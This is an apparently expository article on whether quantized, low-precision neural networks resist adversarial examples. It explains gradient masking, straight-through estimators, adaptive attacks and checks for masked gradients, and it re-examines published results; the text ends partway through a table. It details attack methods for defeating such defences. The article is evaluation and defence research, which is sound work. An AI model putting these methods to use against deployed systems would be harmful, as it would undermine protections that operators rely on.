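# Do adaptive attacks defeat quantization and other low-precision defences?

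## Low-precision networks, adversarial examples and masked gradients

Quantization restricts a neural network's numbers to a small set of allowed values, so that each number takes fewer bits to store and less work to multiply. Engineers use it mainly to fit networks onto phones, sensors and other small devices. Since at least 2017 some researchers have also proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network gets them wrong. They reasoned that a network that rounds its numbers should round away small changes too. But rounding also flattens the slope that most attacks follow, so an attack can fail on a quantized network even when many adversarial examples exist. To tell real resistance from a failed attack, a tester needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence by someone who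 knows how it works.

### Rounding to k bits

An ordinary, full-precision network usually holds its numbers in 32-bit floating point. A k-bit network has only 2ᵏ values to choose from. A common rule, from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns

q(x) = round((2ᵏ − 1)·x) / (2ᵏ − 1)

With k = 8 this gives 256 values, spaced 1/255 apart. With k = 2 it gives four: 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1.

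Designers can apply such a rule to a network's weights (weight quantization) or its activations (activation quantization), and many networks use both. Weights are the parameters that a network learns in training, and they stay fixed while it runs. Activations are the intermediate values that it computes for each input. Zhou and colleagues handle the two separately because their ranges differ. Weights can be negative and have no natural bound, so the method applies a tanh function, rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1, rounds them, and rescales them again to lie between −1 and 1. Activations first pass through a function that keeps them between 0 and 1, and then the formula applies directly. The most extreme case is the binarized network, whose weights, and sometimes activations, are only −1 or +1.

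A network's stated bit width may not apply to every layer. One network in *DoReFa-Net*, with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations, correctly classifies 46.1% of images from ImageNet, a large photo collection. But in most of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept the weights of the first layer, and often the whole last layer, in full precision. Anyone testing a "1-bit" defence should therefore check the bit width of every layer.

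### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier mislabels. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), caps that distance. A common choice is 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

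Classifiers often respond to changes as small as 1/255 of an input's range, even though they should ignore them, since an 8-bit image already discards anything finer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why. A network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so if the weights average 0.1 in size, a change of 1/255 in each input moves the sum by about 1.2.

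Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to a whole network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (the loss being the number that training tries to make small), keeps only the sign of each component, and takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step at a smaller size and, after each one, clips the input back to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture assumes that gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples, which may not be true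 of a quantized network.

PGD is normally a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and any defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model and then tries them on the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) combines black-box queries with transfer. It used 800 queries to train a substitute for a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, and the hosted model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples built on the substitute. Still, an attacker with less access usually does less damage. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos, kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against transfer attacks.

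Those percentages are accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Some papers instead report attack success rate, counted only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. An attack that lowers accuracy from 60% to 30% makes the model misclassify half of those inputs, so its success rate is 50%. Both measures depend on the attack used. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's real robustness, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

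### A change of 0.1 on a 2-bit grid

Take k = 2, so that the rule multiplies by 3, rounds, and divides by 3.

| Input x | 3x | Rounded | Output q(x) | Slope at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.65 | 2 | 0.667 | 0 |

If an attacker moves an input value from 0.35 to 0.45, nothing changes after rounding, because both values round to 0.333. Moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses the boundary at 0.5 and changes the rounded value by 0.333, more than three times the original change. Rounding can therefore remove a small change or amplify it, depending on how close the value is to a boundary, and the attacker can choose which values to change.

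In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) passed 128 images, clean and attacked, through the first layer of an image classifier and compared the two sets of activations with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding narrowed the gap between clean and attacked activations at the smallest perturbation limits, but widened it once the limit passed 3 on the 0–255 scale. The problem is worse in deeper layers, because the gap grows through the network and is already large before rounding. Plain rounding of activations to five bits barely changed the classifier's accuracy on clean images (94.7% against 94.8% in full precision), but made it easier to attack, reducing its accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 30.2%.

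### Which roundings break the gradient

The last column of the table shows the problem for a gradient-based attack. Changing any of the three inputs by a thousandth leaves the output the same, so the derivative is zero. The same holds at every point except the boundaries, where the output jumps and has no derivative. Software computes a network's gradient by the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of all the operations between the input and the loss, so a single zero factor makes the product zero. If every path through the network crosses a rounded activation, the whole gradient is zero and gives FGSM no sign to use. Rounding the input itself has the same effect.

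Rounded weights behave differently. Consider one multiplication, w·x, with w = 0.6. Two-bit rounding turns w into 0.667, and the derivative with respect to x is then 0.667, a slightly different number from before and a perfectly usable one. Once the model is deployed its rounded weights are constants, and an attacker who differentiates with respect to the input never has to differentiate the rounding. A network with quantized weights and full-precision activations therefore has ordinary gradients with respect to its input. (Training is another matter. There the weights are the variables, so rounding them blocks the trainer's gradient even though it leaves the attacker's alone.)

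Trainers needed a way round this long before attackers did. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave the usual one its name, the straight-through estimator. They worked with units that output 0 or 1 at random, and simply copied the gradient at a unit's output back to its input. For rounding, the equivalent trick keeps the real rounding on the forward pass, when the network computes its answer, and treats it on the backward pass as the identity function, whose slope is 1. Lin and colleagues write it in one line:

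y = x + stop_gradient(q(x) − x)

The value of y is exactly q(x), but its derivative is 1 because the software treats the stopped term as a constant. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the name has since become ambiguous. Some authors use it for this constant slope of 1, and others for a more principled estimator derived for random binary units. Papers on quantized defences generally use it for the constant slope.

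A slope of 1 is wrong at every point in the 2-bit table. It is right on average, though, since q(x) climbs from 0 to 1 as x does. At 0.45 the estimator points upwards, and a push of 0.1 in that direction crosses the boundary. At 0.35 it also points upwards, and the same push is wasted. Athalye and colleagues took the estimator over from training and used it to attack defences that process the input in a way nobody can differentiate. Individual steps are inexact, they found, but the errors average out over many steps well enough to reach an adversarial example, at the price of more iterations. (Their more general method, BPDA, allows smooth stand-ins other than the identity.)

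The quality of the approximation probably depends on the grid. At 8 bits the steps are tiny, so the identity closely matches rounding. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared full-precision networks that decode imagined movements from brain signals with simulated 8-bit versions that allowed gradients to be computed. For the network called EEGNet, the two versions' input gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Under PGD, accuracy was 22.83% for the full-precision version and 22.57% for the 8-bit version, so rounding neither protected the network nor hid its gradients. At one or two bits the identity is a much cruder approximation, and the same result may not hold.

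### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which also notes that such models often remain vulnerable to examples built on a smooth version of the same model. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) repeats this warning for heavily quantized networks. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the defence's design, and they distinguish three forms.

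Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative or its arithmetic is numerically unstable. Activation rounding shatters gradients, whether or not its designers meant it to hinder an attacker.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a defence picks its bit width at random for every input, a gradient computed at one bit width may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker therefore has to average gradients over many random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

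Vanishing or exploding gradients may be mathematically correct, but they are too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues traced them to very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it. Binarized networks can have the same problem without such long computations. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) examined networks in which only the weights were binary. By the argument above, these networks have ordinary gradients, yet PGD did much worse on them than on full-precision networks. Gupta and Ajanthan point out that the input gradient is the product of two factors: how the network's outputs respond to the input, and an error signal, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. When a network assigns a probability of almost exactly 1 to the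 correct class, the error signal vanishes, and so does the gradient.

Large logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, make gradient masking more likely. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) reports that one binarized network's logits were about four times larger than those of comparable full-precision networks. Because the conversion is exponential, increasing the gap between two classes' logits from 5 to 20 shrinks the error signal from about 0.0067 to about two billionths. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient hurts them only if the computer rounds it to zero or numerical error swamps it. Rescaling the logits before computing the loss can restore the signal. A defence that rounds only its weights therefore avoids the masking caused by the rounding step's zero slope, but large logits could still mask its gradients.

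### How much a failed attack proves

A failed PGD attack does not show that a network has no adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its defender has to show that no attack can work. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the attack limits set in each defence's paper.

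Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and conclude that only failed adaptive attacks provide much evidence of it. Their adaptive attacker knows the whole defence, except perhaps a small secret such as fresh random numbers, and begins by asking what could defeat it. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not an adaptive attack, however strong those attacks are, because they were tuned against other models. The attacker must also keep to the conditions claimed for the defence, so success with changes of 16/255 does not refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 8/255.

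Authors often use "adaptive" more loosely than that. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on defences for language models that look up documents, treats Carlini and colleagues' definition as standard but grades its own attack as "adaptive but minimal", which is unusually frank. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence without asking what the new defence changed. Testers can easily make this mistake with the straight-through estimator, because it is now a standard component that they can add to PGD without further thought.

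A defence from October 2026 illustrates the danger. In *QCLR*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) round both the inputs and the internal features of networks that recognize human actions from joint positions, partly to "break" the gradient. They attacked the defence with straight-through gradients, as they should. In one test, on a model called SkeletonCLR with feature rounding alone, 300 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.01 succeeded on 5.94% of the inputs that the model had classified correctly. APGD-DLR, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size and uses a loss based on differences between logits, succeeded on 100% of them in 100 steps with a limit of 0.005. Any change within 0.005 is also within 0.01, so every one of those inputs had an adversarial example within PGD's limit, and PGD failed to find one for about 94% of them. Both attacks already used straight-through gradients to handle the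 rounding, which suggests that PGD failed for another reason, most likely its loss or its step size.

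## Stating what the low precision is supposed to contribute

The claim that quantization makes a model robust is too vague for any experiment to refute. If an attack succeeds, the defender can reply that the perturbation was too large, or that fewer bits would have stopped it. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), lists studies in which plain quantization improved robustness and others in which it reduced it. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, traced the conflict to differences in how researchers had trained and rounded their networks. To make the claim testable, the defender has to specify which numbers the defence rounds and to how many bits, which attacker it should withstand and up to what limit, and which full-precision network it should beat.

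### Details that change the answer

Li and colleagues attacked rounded versions of ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD with a limit of 1/255, rounding the activations to two bits raised accuracy by 33.47 points, while rounding the weights to two bits raised it by only 7.31 points. At 8/255 the benefit disappeared. Networks without adversarial training, which attacks a network as it learns and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly, kept at most 0.02% accuracy at any bit width. Tests at 1/255 and 8/255 can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. It is also unclear whether rounding activations helped more because it absorbed small changes or because it blocked the gradient.

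The choice of attacker matters as much. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network of the kind that runs on microcontrollers. The best attack that used the network's confidence scores lowered its accuracy by 19.7 points. The researchers then trained a substitute on the network's outputs for 50,000 queries. Adversarial examples transferred from the substitute lowered the original network's accuracy by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%.

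If two networks differ in more than precision, the effect of another difference can be mistaken for the effect of rounding. Li and colleagues rounded an adversarially trained network to four bits with no further training, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 47.84%, compared with 46.43% in full precision. When they fine-tuned the 4-bit network on clean images, its accuracy fell to 0.10%. The same fine-tuning left the full-precision network with 0.00%, so rounding does not explain the loss.

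The claim should also include clean accuracy. Rehman and Shafique also deleted 70% of the weights from one of their brain-signal decoders, and its accuracy under PGD was 24.01%, slightly better than the original's 22.83%. But its clean accuracy fell from 57.39% to 25.96%, about chance level for four classes. Their comparison is a good model in other ways. They kept the data, architecture and attack settings the same for every version, ran PGD from five random starts, and checked in a pilot that 50 steps did no more damage than 20. They also transferred attacks in both directions between the full-precision and 8-bit versions, and confirmed that the simulated 8-bit network's predictions matched those from the actual device 95–98% of the time.

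### What each explanation predicts

The most common explanation is that rounding erases small changes. If so, the benefit should come from rounding inputs or activations, since those are the numbers an attacker disturbs. It should appear at small perturbation limits and disappear or reverse at larger ones. It should also hold against transferred attacks, because whether rounding removes a change doesn't depend on which model the attacker used to find it.

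Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, found that 2-bit and 4-bit versions of an ImageNet classifier, as expected, beat the 32-bit version at small perturbation limits and then lost accuracy faster as the limit grew. But they also suspect that rounding distorted the gradients, which would weaken the attacks without erasing any of the perturbation. Some of their other results look too good, probably because the attack was too weak. An adversarially trained full-precision network lost less than 4 points of accuracy to PGD at a limit of 0.03, whereas the one that Li and colleagues trained lost about 31 at 8/255, which is almost the same limit.

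A second explanation is that coarse weights act as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, made this geometric. Coarse weights allow fewer positions for the boundaries between classes, so a network has less freedom to squeeze a boundary between neighbouring inputs. With q-bit weights and n inputs, they estimate the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary as

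d ≈ 1 / (2^(q+1/2) · n^(3/2))

Removing one bit doubles the distance. The formula's values are much too pessimistic (about 0.000016 for 1-bit weights and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit), but the trend it predicts can be tested. Coarse weights should reduce accuracy on clean and barely perturbed inputs, then start to help once the perturbation passes some critical strength. Erasure predicts the opposite, so plotting accuracy against epsilon for networks with only their weights rounded and networks with only their activations rounded can help separate the two explanations.

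Gorsline and colleagues did find such a crossover, at a limit of 0.01 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But their evidence is thin, because they used small networks with a single hidden layer, attacked them only with FGSM, and list gradient masking among the possible reasons for their best result.

More recent measurements suggest that rounding mostly moves boundaries around. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) estimated the distance from each input to the boundary between its two leading classes, by dividing the gap between their logits by the slope of that gap. For a small digit classifier, the tenth percentile of this distance was 0.181 in full precision, 0.185 with 4-bit weights and 0.045 with 2-bit weights. The inputs nearest a boundary therefore gained almost nothing at four bits and lost three quarters of their distance at two. (This network had its weights rounded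 only after training. Gorsline and colleagues trained with the rounding in place, which gives a network the chance to adapt.)

When Kiselev rounded a CIFAR-10 classifier's weights to six bits, accuracy fell by 0.29 points, but 5.3% of all decisions changed, including 24.5% of those on the images closest to a boundary. Changes should be concentrated near boundaries, because if rounding shifts no logit by more than η, an image whose correct class leads by more than 2η keeps its label. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same even when the decision boundaries move. Kiselev ran no attacks, so these results do not show whether the rounded networks are easier or harder to fool.

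Other work on low-precision weights also treats them as a source of damage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks tolerate weight rounding poorly. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) carefully chose settings for each layer, which restored such networks to full-precision robustness but did not exceed it. For language models with very few bits, *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes extra steps to preserve smoothness, which would hardly be necessary if low-precision weights provided it on their own.

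The third explanation starts from the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. FGSM and PGD extrapolate linearly from the gradient, so they should do badly against a network made of flat steps and sudden jumps. This doesn't imply that adversarial examples are rarer or farther away. Jaggedness alone should help against attacks that follow the network's own gradient but not against examples from a smoother model, which is the pattern of gradient masking.

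### Error amplification and the penalty against it

Defensive Quantization, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2019, relies on erasure and on a diagnosis of why erasure fails in ordinary networks. As their 3-bit test showed, rounding shrinks the disturbance from an attack only while it is small, and the disturbance grows from layer to layer. They call this growth error amplification. They measure the disturbance as the distance between a layer's clean and attacked activations, divided by the size of the clean ones.

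Rounding can reduce the disturbance from an attack only if most activations lie well away from a rounding boundary. Suppose that the allowed values are s apart and an attacker moves an activation by d, which is less than s. If the activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, it crosses one with probability d/s, and its rounded value then jumps by s. The average move is still d, but the average squared move is s·d, which is larger than d², and the distance measure sums squared moves. At small limits, most activations in the network in question probably do lie far enough from a boundary. The network clips its activations to between 0 and 6, and many of them will be at or near zero, while the first boundary of a 3-bit grid is at about 0.43.

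The remedy is to keep the disturbance small in every layer. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input never changes its output by more than L times as much. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pointed out that the layers' constants multiply, so the bound for a whole network can grow exponentially with depth. If each of 28 layers enlarged a disturbance by 20%, it would end up about 165 times its original size.

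For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch any input. Computing it at every training step is expensive. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a penalty from Parseval networks and added it to the training loss:

(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, each term equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of that layer's matrix. Training therefore pushes every σ towards 1, where the layer neither stretches nor shrinks a disturbance.

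The penalty encourages this behaviour without guaranteeing it, for several reasons:

- **Convolutions.** A convolutional layer reuses each input value at several positions, which can enlarge a disturbance even when all the singular values of the flattened weights are 1. Cisse and colleagues rescale the layer's output to compensate. Lin and colleagues describe the flattening but not the rescaling. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) objects that such a penalty is well defined only for two-dimensional weight matrices, such as those of fully connected layers.
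- **Batch normalization.** This step rescales each channel by a learned factor that the penalty ignores. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) criticizes Parseval networks on this ground, and Defensive Quantization uses batch normalization in every block.
- **The rounding itself.** A rounding step has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change can push a value over a boundary. The penalty can limit what reaches the rounding, but each rounding can still add up to one full step to the difference between two values.

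*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network's decision is guaranteed not to change within a distance of m/(√2·L), where m is the winning class's lead over the next and L is a known Lipschitz constant for the whole network. This distance is Euclidean, the kind that the penalty controls, but the attacks limit the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Even if L were 1, the winning class would need a lead of 2.46 for this rule to guarantee the decision. Lin and colleagues certify no such distance, so the case for their defence depends on how it performs against attacks.

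### Separating the penalty from the rounding

The first test used a Wide ResNet, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues rounded its activations, left its weights in full precision, and attacked it with FGSM at a limit of 8/255, using straight-through gradients. These are the percentages that it still classified correctly:

| Penalty strength β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
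|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| 0.0003 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.0006 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 0.001 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

Most of the best rounded network's gain comes from the penalty. That network reaches 51.8%, compared with 39.3% for the undefended one, but the strongest penalty reaches 49.1% without rounding. Rounding adds at most 2.7 points to that, and only when the best of five bit widths is picked after seeing the results. Of the fifteen penalised and rounded networks, eight beat the full-precision network with the same penalty, and the average difference is 0.24 points.

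The effect of bit width also doesn't fit the erasure explanation. Lin and colleagues write that robustness is better with fewer bits, since a coarser grid can remove larger disturbances. That is roughly true in the two middle rows, but with the strongest penalty the best result is at five bits, the finest grid they tried. The table supports the more modest claim that the penalty stops rounding from doing harm. At four bits, the penalty raises accuracy under FGSM from 19.0% to 49.8%.

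(Even the full-precision column may combine two ingredients. Following Parseval networks, Lin and colleagues also changed how their residual networks combine the outputs of different layers, replacing plain sums with weighted averages.)

### Stronger attacks and transferred ones

FGSM takes only one step, so the next comparison uses PGD, which takes several. For these tests, Lin and colleagues used 1-bit activations and a penalty strength of 0.002. They made the transferred examples on a separately trained network of a different design. The table gives accuracy in percent, with attack perturbations limited to 8/255.

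| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 39 | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Ordinary, with the defence | 95.9 | 53 | 4 | 59 | 50 |
| Adversarial (randomized FGSM) | 91.6 | 52 | 43 | 89 | 91 |
| The same, with the defence | 94.0 | 63 | 50 | 91 | 92 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.6 | 46 | 44 | 83 | 83 |
| The same, with the defence | 87.5 | 53 | 50 | 86 | 86 |

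With ordinary training, the defended network keeps 53% accuracy under FGSM and 4% under PGD. Most of the images that withstood FGSM therefore have adversarial examples within the same limit, and the 2.7 points that rounding might have added are weak evidence of real robustness.

According to the text, the defence "consistently improves the black-box robustness", but the CIFAR-10 results under transferred attacks contradict this. With ordinary training, accuracy under transferred PGD falls from 64% to 50%, and five of the six transfer results at limits of 2, 8 and 16 get worse. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding results improve by 1 or 2 points at most limits. The drop on CIFAR-10 is not a sign of gradient masking, since PGD on the defended network itself lowers accuracy far more than transferred PGD does, but erasure should have helped against transferred changes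 as well.

The gains on top of adversarial training are the best evidence for the defence. Adding it to PGD training raises accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% and slightly raises clean accuracy. Two things limit what we can conclude from these gains.

Lin and colleagues ran a short PGD attack, with ten steps of size 1 and a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Ten steps can move a pixel value by at most 10, but the permitted range is 16 wide, so a value that starts near one limit cannot reach the other. More steps, larger steps or several random starts might lower both figures, possibly by different amounts.

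The comparison also changes the penalty and the rounding together. The missing case is an adversarially trained network with the penalty and full-precision activations. Cisse and colleagues found that Parseval networks trained on adversarial examples were more robust than networks with either ingredient alone, so the penalty could account for the whole 6 points. An experiment in the appendix of the Defensive Quantization paper points the same way. There, Lin and colleagues applied PGD training to a smaller network without the penalty, and 2-bit activations lowered its accuracy under PGD from 50.51% to 48.90%. (They ran this experiment to check a tanh-based quantized defence, for which *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) had reported a rise from 48.7% to 72.4%, and attributed that defence's apparent gains to gradient masking.)

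### A later test by competitors

Tao and Wong (2022), in *ODG-Q*, retested Defensive Quantization as a baseline for their method. They used a ResNet-20 with 4-bit weights and activations on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The defence raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 9.1% to 24.3%. It also raised accuracy under transferred PGD, from 22.8% to 29.7%, but lowered it under transferred FGSM, from 43.9% to 41.0%.

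These figures are probably too high. Li and colleagues attacked 4-bit networks of the same design, also without adversarial training, and reduced their accuracy to at most 0.02% at this limit, whereas the undefended network here kept 9.1%. Tao and Wong's method keeps 81% under PGD on the network itself but only 47–49% under transferred PGD. The transferred attack should be the weaker one, so this suggests masked gradients. They did not test the penalty without rounding either. In their experiments, plain adversarial training with five-step PGD reached 54.5% under the 20-step attack, more than twice the figure for Defensive Quantization, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 72.1% against 84.7%.

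## Testing whether the gradients are masked

Tao and Wong's results looked suspicious because a transferred attack did more damage than a direct one. Most tests for masked gradients similarly compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can and more. If the better-equipped attacker does worse, their attack has missed adversarial examples.

### Five checks, cheapest first

The checks assume that the attack has a nonzero gradient to follow. Without a straight-through estimator, a network with rounded activations gives FGSM a zero gradient, and the attack returns the original image. If accuracy under attack exactly equals clean accuracy, a zero gradient is the first explanation to rule out.

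1. Doubling the number of PGD steps should not change the result much, and it should never help the defender, because an attacker can always keep the best input found so far. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1 on the 0–255 scale. Tramèr and colleagues criticized one evaluation that stopped after ten steps of ε/10. Those ten steps are just enough to get from the original image to the limit, with none left over for correcting a wrong turn.

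2. PGD should beat FGSM, because it can correct its course after each step. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck at a local optimum, or its step size is wrong.

3. A white-box attack should beat a transferred one, because a white-box attacker could also train a substitute. Suppose accuracy is 70% under the white-box attack and 60% under transfer, with the same limit. Then at least 10% of the inputs have adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks input by input, since averages can hide such misses.

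4. Accuracy should fall as the perturbation limit rises, and reach 0% when there is no limit. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit at all, the attacker can swap in a picture of something else.

5. Random search within the limit should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points per input. For a hundred inputs that means ten million runs of the network, which is a good reason to leave this check until last. Random changes rarely fool a network, so if they succeed where PGD fails, PGD is doing very badly.

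The 8-bit brain-signal decoder that Rehman and Shafique tested gave a normal result on the third check. Attacks transferred from the full-precision version left it with 22.78% accuracy, slightly more than the 22.57% it kept under direct PGD. Attacks transferred in the other direction were also slightly weaker than direct ones.

### What a failure or a pass means

A failed check shows that the reported accuracy under attack is too high. It doesn't prove that masking is the cause, since a coding error or a badly chosen step size can produce the same pattern, and the network may still have some robustness. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran most of these checks on eleven published defences for CIFAR-10. One of them, Adversarial Interpolation, failed the fourth check because it still classified 4.0% of images correctly under PGD with no limit on perturbation size. With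 perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 73.5% under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack, a widely used package that combines several gradient attacks with a black-box one. The PGD result was therefore too high, as the failed check indicated, but some of the remaining 39.0% may reflect real robustness.

Small failures can also be noise. A network that Gomes trained with PGD at 16/255 kept 38.0% accuracy under PGD and 36.0% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The accuracies in Gomes's table differ by steps of half a point or a whole point, so they probably come from 100 or 200 images, and a two-point gap is weak evidence of masking.

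Passing these checks is even weaker evidence. Gomes also tested a defence called Feature Scatter. PGD lowered its accuracy more than FGSM did (to 67.5%, against 71.5%), SPSA did about as well as PGD (67.0%), and unbounded PGD lowered it to 0%. Yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 39.0%. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that its defence passed the last three checks and a version of the second, with numbers for each, but the defence's accuracy was 44.83% under 40-step PGD and only 39.43% under AutoAttack.

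Every check compares one attack with another, so if all the attacks fail for the same reason, their results can still come out in the expected order. Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

### Tanh rounding with adversarial training

Rakin, Yi and colleagues proposed one of the first defences based on rounded activations, in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*. A tanh function squeezes each activation to between −1 and 1, and the defence then rounds it to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced levels, where k is the number of bits. With two bits, the levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. A "dynamic" version also learns the thresholds between levels during adversarial training.

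On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, the full-precision network kept 48.70% accuracy under PGD. The dynamic networks did far better (percentages below). The last two columns give accuracy under attacks transferred from full-precision substitute networks of two designs.

| Activation bits | PGD | FGSM | From VGG-16 | From AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.62 | 76.09 | 49.18 | 79.74 |
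| 2 | 79.83 | 76.37 | 60.46 | 82.11 |
| 3 | 75.01 | 74.51 | 60.85 | 82.59 |

All three networks fail the second check, because one step of FGSM does more damage than PGD, which ran for only seven steps. They also fail the third check with VGG-16 as the substitute. If the VGG-16 attack had the same limits as PGD, then PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 19% of the images at two bits and 28% at one bit. Rakin and colleagues noticed both results and attributed the success of the VGG-16 attack to that network's greater capacity. But a white-box attack should have found at least as many adversarial examples, however good the substitute was. The defence would have passed the third check if AlexNet had been the only substitute, so a tester should try several.

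Two more of their results are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear. ZOO, which estimates gradients from the network's output scores, succeeded on 81.75% of images against the full-precision network and on none against the rounded networks. Rakin and colleagues explain that the rounding stops ZOO from estimating the gradient, which is a form of gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification, failed on every image against the adversarially trained networks, including the full-precision one, whose accuracy PGD had cut almost in half. The Carlini–Wagner attack was therefore probably too weak, or stopped too early, to reveal any difference in robustness between the networks.

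Lin and colleagues then retested the idea with fixed 2-bit levels, and added a third network that rounded its activations after ReLU6, a function that clips them to between 0 and 6. All three were ResNet-18 networks with PGD adversarial training. The transferred examples came from a separately trained VGG-16. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
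|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47 | 50.51 | 65.58 |
| Tanh, 2 bits | 81.60 | 71.03 | 61.57 |
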